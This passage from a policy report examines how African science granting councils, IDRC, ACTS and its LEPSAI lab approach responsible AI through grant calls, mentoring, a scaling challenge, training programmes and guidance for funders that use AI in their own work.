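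The competition has a total of US$12 million, according to ICTworks, which does not specify how much is for AI. A consortium in the AI stream must have members from at least three countries whose councils support that stream. ICTworks lists Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana and Tanzania as examples. This incomplete list includes none of the three countries from the 2023 call. Malawi takes part in the competition through NCST, according to the University of Malawi.

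The AI stream is also broader than the trilateral call, because teams can expand the use of AI systems that have already proved successful or support start-ups. According to ICTworks, proposals should build on the African Union's Continental AI Strategy. Expanding a system to more clinics or farms exposes more people to its errors, so bias and monitoring matter more here than they did for small prototypes.

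The first stage of the application has no obvious place for applicants to address those questions. According to the University of Cape Town, applicants write four descriptions of up to 500 words each, covering the development problem and intended users, the research question, the consortium, and the methods and expected outputs. They also supply CVs and letters of commitment. The university lists no separate statement on ethics, data protection or the risks of AI. IDRC may ask for these in the full proposals, when it has fewer applicants and more detailed plans to assess.

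Applicants must declare whether they used generative AI to prepare their application, and they remain responsible for its contents. This rule applies in all five streams, including to teams whose research has nothing to do with AI. It helps reviewers judge how applicants wrote a proposal, but not the safety of an AI system that the team wants to build.

The competition has not yet produced any awards. Full proposals are due on 4 December 2026, according to *IDRC* (2026), a notice from Memorial University in Canada. IDRC plans to inform successful applicants in February 2027 and approve the awards on 3 May.

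## Responsible AI guidance and training, and how much reaches the councils

ACTS does not appear to have published a responsible AI framework or course for the granting councils. Its support for them covers research competitions in general. ACTS used money from AI4D to develop its AI guidance, which is mainly for people who build AI systems.

The councils have taken an interest in the subject. The theme of the symposium that closed SGCI's November 2024 forum included AI in research management, according to Daily News' *Research funding governments priority* (2024). A year later, delegates from 18 countries discussed AI at a meeting in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe. The Global Research Council's *GRC Sub-Saharan Africa Regional Meeting and the SGCI Academic Symposium* records that they saw AI as useful but risky, and wanted strong regulation and data protection. They thought it could make research on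 sustainability cheaper, but worried about jobs, the environment and inequality.

Edger Kamusoko, who chairs the board of Zimbabwe's council, warned that AI may not serve Africa well without ethical regulation (Gambiza, 2025, *African research leaders urge ethical AI frameworks*). Neither account of the meeting mentions who would write the rules or by when.

### LEPSAI's mentoring of AI innovators

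ACTS's laboratory, LEPSAI, helps innovators bring their AI systems to more users responsibly. IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)* lists a four-year grant of CAD 1,977,900 for mentoring, a framework for putting responsible AI into practice in African settings, and case studies of systems ready to expand.

The mentors come from an earlier programme of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international body that became part of the OECD's work in mid-2024. GPAI described that programme in *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions* (2024), which it published without asking member governments for approval.

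According to ACTS, each team in LEPSAI's programme uses its own AI system as a case study. Mentors meet the team regularly and teach how responsible AI relates to human rights, gender equality, diversity and inclusion, and how to expand a system ethically. The mentors also meet each other once a month to compare problems. Gender at Work and the Ladysmith Collective, which specialise in gender and inclusion, helped train the mentors. ACTS also plans to have users, such as school students, give the teams feedback.

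Thirteen African innovators received this support in the year to spring 2025, according to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), an annual review of AI4D. They worked on health, education, agriculture, and climate and the environment. LEPSAI gave the mentors a responsible AI audit tool from GIZ, the German development agency, but FCDO does not explain what the tool checks.

One of the systems FCDO linked to the mentoring is BESHTE, a chatbot from the University of Embu in Kenya. It gives young people information about HIV testing in English, Swahili and Sheng (a Kenyan slang), and 500 of them had used it. A privacy failure could expose a teenager's HIV status, so the developers need advice on privacy as well as accuracy.

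There is no evidence yet that the mentoring makes AI systems safer, so a council that copied the programme now would be adopting a method that is still experimental. FCDO knew of no published research on how responsible AI mentoring tools work in practice, especially in Africa. It did not score AI4D's support for scaling that year because it expected no results so early. LEPSAI had already replaced its three-tier structure with a mix of two and three tiers to give mentors and innovators more direct contact.

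IDRC developed the mentoring for AI4D's own projects, not the councils' projects. As a next step, FCDO recommended offering a shorter version to AI4D's university laboratories. This could still help the councils. AI4D had set up or was planning laboratories in 11 countries, ten of which take part in SGCI-3. A council in one of those countries could ask local specialists to review AI proposals or train its staff. None of the three countries in the trilateral call is among the 11.

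### The 2025 scaling challenge

In July 2025 LEPSAI opened a competition for AI systems already in use. ACTS's call for applications offered US$100,000, depending on how far a system had developed, for projects of up to 12 months. Individuals, companies, research institutions and consortia in sub-Saharan Africa could apply, so a team with an earlier grant from a council was eligible if its system was in use. The three-country pregnancy project might have qualified under gender equality, since health was not a separate theme.

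A panel judged the applications on seven criteria. Several of these criteria would also work in a council's call for proposals, depending on whether the council wanted to fund new research or expand an existing system.

| Criterion | What LEPSAI looked for | Use in a council's call |
|---|---|---|
| Innovativeness | A new and exciting solution | Any AI call |
| Usefulness and impact | A problem that affects many people, or some people deeply | Any AI call |
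| Users | A clear group of users and a commitment to work closely with them | Any AI call |
| Viability | A working system that users have tried | Calls to expand existing systems |
| Scalability | Potential to expand and willingness to do so "aggressively" | Calls to expand existing systems, after a safety check |
| Responsibility | Evidence of responsible development so far and a commitment to continue | Any AI call, with more specific questions |
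| Collaboration | Commitment to the mentoring programme | Calls that offer mentoring |

The criteria for scalability and responsibility could conflict. A team that pauses its expansion to investigate errors is acting responsibly but might look less ambitious. ACTS published no weights for the criteria, so it is unclear which mattered more to the judges.

"Responsibility" is also too broad for a reviewer to score consistently. The call does offer a way to make it more precise, because it divides the development of an AI system into five stages: defining the problem, collecting data, building the model, putting it into use and expanding it. A council could ask one question about each. For an app that detects crop disease, these might be:

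- Why is AI better than the advice farmers already get?
- Which regions and crop varieties are missing from the photographs?
- How often does the app miss a disease, and how often does it report one that is not there?
- Whom can a farmer contact after a wrong diagnosis?
- What must the team test again before it offers the app in another region?

The first question follows a condition of the challenge, which required applicants to show that no existing solution was adequate and that AI would make a meaningful difference. A similar condition would help a council avoid paying for AI where a cheaper method works just as well.

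LEPSAI also required applicants to assess how responsible their own systems were. This makes teams think about risks early, but applicants competing for money have a reason to judge themselves kindly. The challenge included an independent assessment focused on responsible AI, gender and inclusion. Only selected teams received it, so it could help them improve their systems but came too late to inform the judging.

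A council could copy the self-assessment at almost no cost. Independent assessments would be harder to afford with grants as small as those in the trilateral call, so a council would do better to hire one assessor for all its health projects than to expect each team to find its own. The council could then write into the contract that a team may not use its system with patients until it has fixed any serious problems.

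### The "Africanized" toolbox

ACTS said in July 2025 that it was developing a responsible AI toolbox, but no finished version appears to be public. FCDO's review, from three months earlier, reports that the project had identified a toolbox with partners and drafted a template for a mentoring playbook. The word "identified" suggests that the partners chose an existing set of tools, which ACTS may then have begun to adapt.

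The framework that IDRC's grant is meant to produce may be the same thing under another name, or a separate document. IDRC describes it as support for innovators. A council could draw questions for applicants from it, but would need a different document for its own decisions, such as how much risk to accept in a small grant and when to stop payments.

### Training and support for the councils

The training councils do receive is mostly about running a funding agency well. From 26 to 28 November 2025, delegations from 12 countries, including Malawi and Zimbabwe but not Zambia, attended a workshop in Dakar on research excellence, research ethics and financial practice. The workshop concluded a series of national workshops, and the organisers wanted the councils to compare what they had learned and agree how to make it part of their normal work, according to AAU's *Research Excellence and GFGP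 Workshop* (2025).

The abbreviation in that title stands for Good Financial Grant Practice, a standard for managing grant money. Councils at the workshop also learned to use a self-assessment tool for finding weaknesses in their systems, and discussed how research comes to affect the world outside universities.

Ethics was a smaller part of the programme than the workshop's title suggests. None of the five objectives that AAU (2025) lists is specifically about research ethics, though a senior official from Senegal's research ministry stressed its importance in his opening speech. AAU's account does not mention AI. The self-assessment tool could still be an easy way to introduce the subject, because a few added questions would show whether a council has reviewers who understand AI and whether its contracts cover what happens to an AI system after the grant ends.

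At a more technical meeting in Bulawayo two weeks later, IT and grants staff from 12 countries discussed how to adapt and maintain a digital grant management system (Matika, 2025, *African Research Councils unite to enhance digital funding systems*). Councils need reliable digital records before they can sensibly use AI to process applications.

South Africa's HSRC works with councils on data governance, which is closer to the concerns about AI. The work aims to help councils use data as evidence for policy and decisions, according to HSRC's *Strengthening data governance in African science granting councils for robust STI policymaking*. This differs from teaching them to judge the data behind an AI model, but both raise some of the same questions, such as where data came from, who may use them and whether they are complete. Staff who can answer these questions about their council's own records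 should find it easier to ask them of applicants.

### The Capacity Strengthening Hub

SGCI-3 gives AI a more definite place in the councils' training. In its 2026 call, IDRC sought a training coordinator to run a Capacity Strengthening Hub covering eight areas, including AI tools, research ethics and data stewardship. The Hub's budget is up to CAD 500,000 over about two and a half years, roughly a quarter of LEPSAI's grant. Spread evenly over 20 councils, this is about CAD 10,000 a year each.

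The comparison with LEPSAI may understate the support for councils, because the Hub's budget is mainly for coordination. The Hub is to assess each council's needs, draft annual training plans, run an online library of guidelines and training materials, and monitor progress. Other organisations are to deliver the training with separate money. IDRC says the Hub may help identify trainers but cannot hire them, because SGCI will invite bids and award the contracts.

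IDRC also bars the Hub from researching or writing material on new themes, and elsewhere in its call for proposals it gives AI as an example of one. The Hub could therefore report that councils need a guide to assessing AI proposals, and later put the guide in its library, but SGCI would have to pay another organisation to write it. That could be ACTS, which has experience with the councils and with AI.

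ACTS could also have bid to run the Hub. IDRC allowed intergovernmental organisations based in sub-Saharan Africa to apply if their teams could work in English and French. It excluded the councils that would benefit from the Hub, to avoid a conflict of interest. IDRC planned to tell applicants the result by 25 May 2026 and to start the work on 1 July, but it is unclear who won and whether the Hub has opened.

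At the forum in Windhoek that autumn, according to Minja, Amos Nungu told delegates that councils needed reliable systems for setting priorities, evaluating proposals, monitoring projects and communicating results. There is no sign yet that training on AI has begun under SGCI-3.

### Guidance for funders that use AI themselves

A council that wants to use AI in its own work can already turn to guidance from abroad. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025) is a handbook on the responsible use of AI and machine learning by research funders. The Research on Research Institute's launch page, *AI is changing research funding*, lists 13 funders that contributed to the handbook. Most are European, the others are Australian and Canadian, and none is African.

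Saudi and Turkish research agencies produced the Global Research Council's 37-page discussion paper, *Research Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). African councils would need to check how well advice from larger or richer agencies suits them. An agency that receives thousands of applications a year may save a great deal of time with AI, but a council that receives 50 might spend more on buying and testing the software than it saves.

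Councils need such guidance even if people make every final decision. Suppose a council has 400 applications and money for 20 grants. To save time, it uses software to set aside the 200 weakest proposals, and reviewers read only the rest. If the software wrongly sets aside two proposals that the reviewers would have funded, a tenth of the grants go to different teams, even though people formally chose every winner.

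The council might not notice. If reviewers read a random sample of 50 of the 200 discarded proposals, they would have a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two. If they read all 200, they would find both but lose the time the software had saved. It would be safer to use the software only to sort proposals by subject or suggest reviewers, where staff can correct a mistake before anyone loses a grant.

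Past funding decisions are another source of error. In the Research Professional News figures, men received most of the councils' awards. Software trained on those awards to predict which proposals will win could favour fields or career histories more common among men, even if the council removed applicants' names and sex.

Some of the handbook's contributors already have links with the councils. Wellcome and the German Research Foundation help fund SGCI-3, as does the research council of Norway, where Jon Holm, who co-wrote the handbook, works. These organisations could help the councils test the advice on the councils' own applications, and the Hub's online library would be an obvious place for an African edition.
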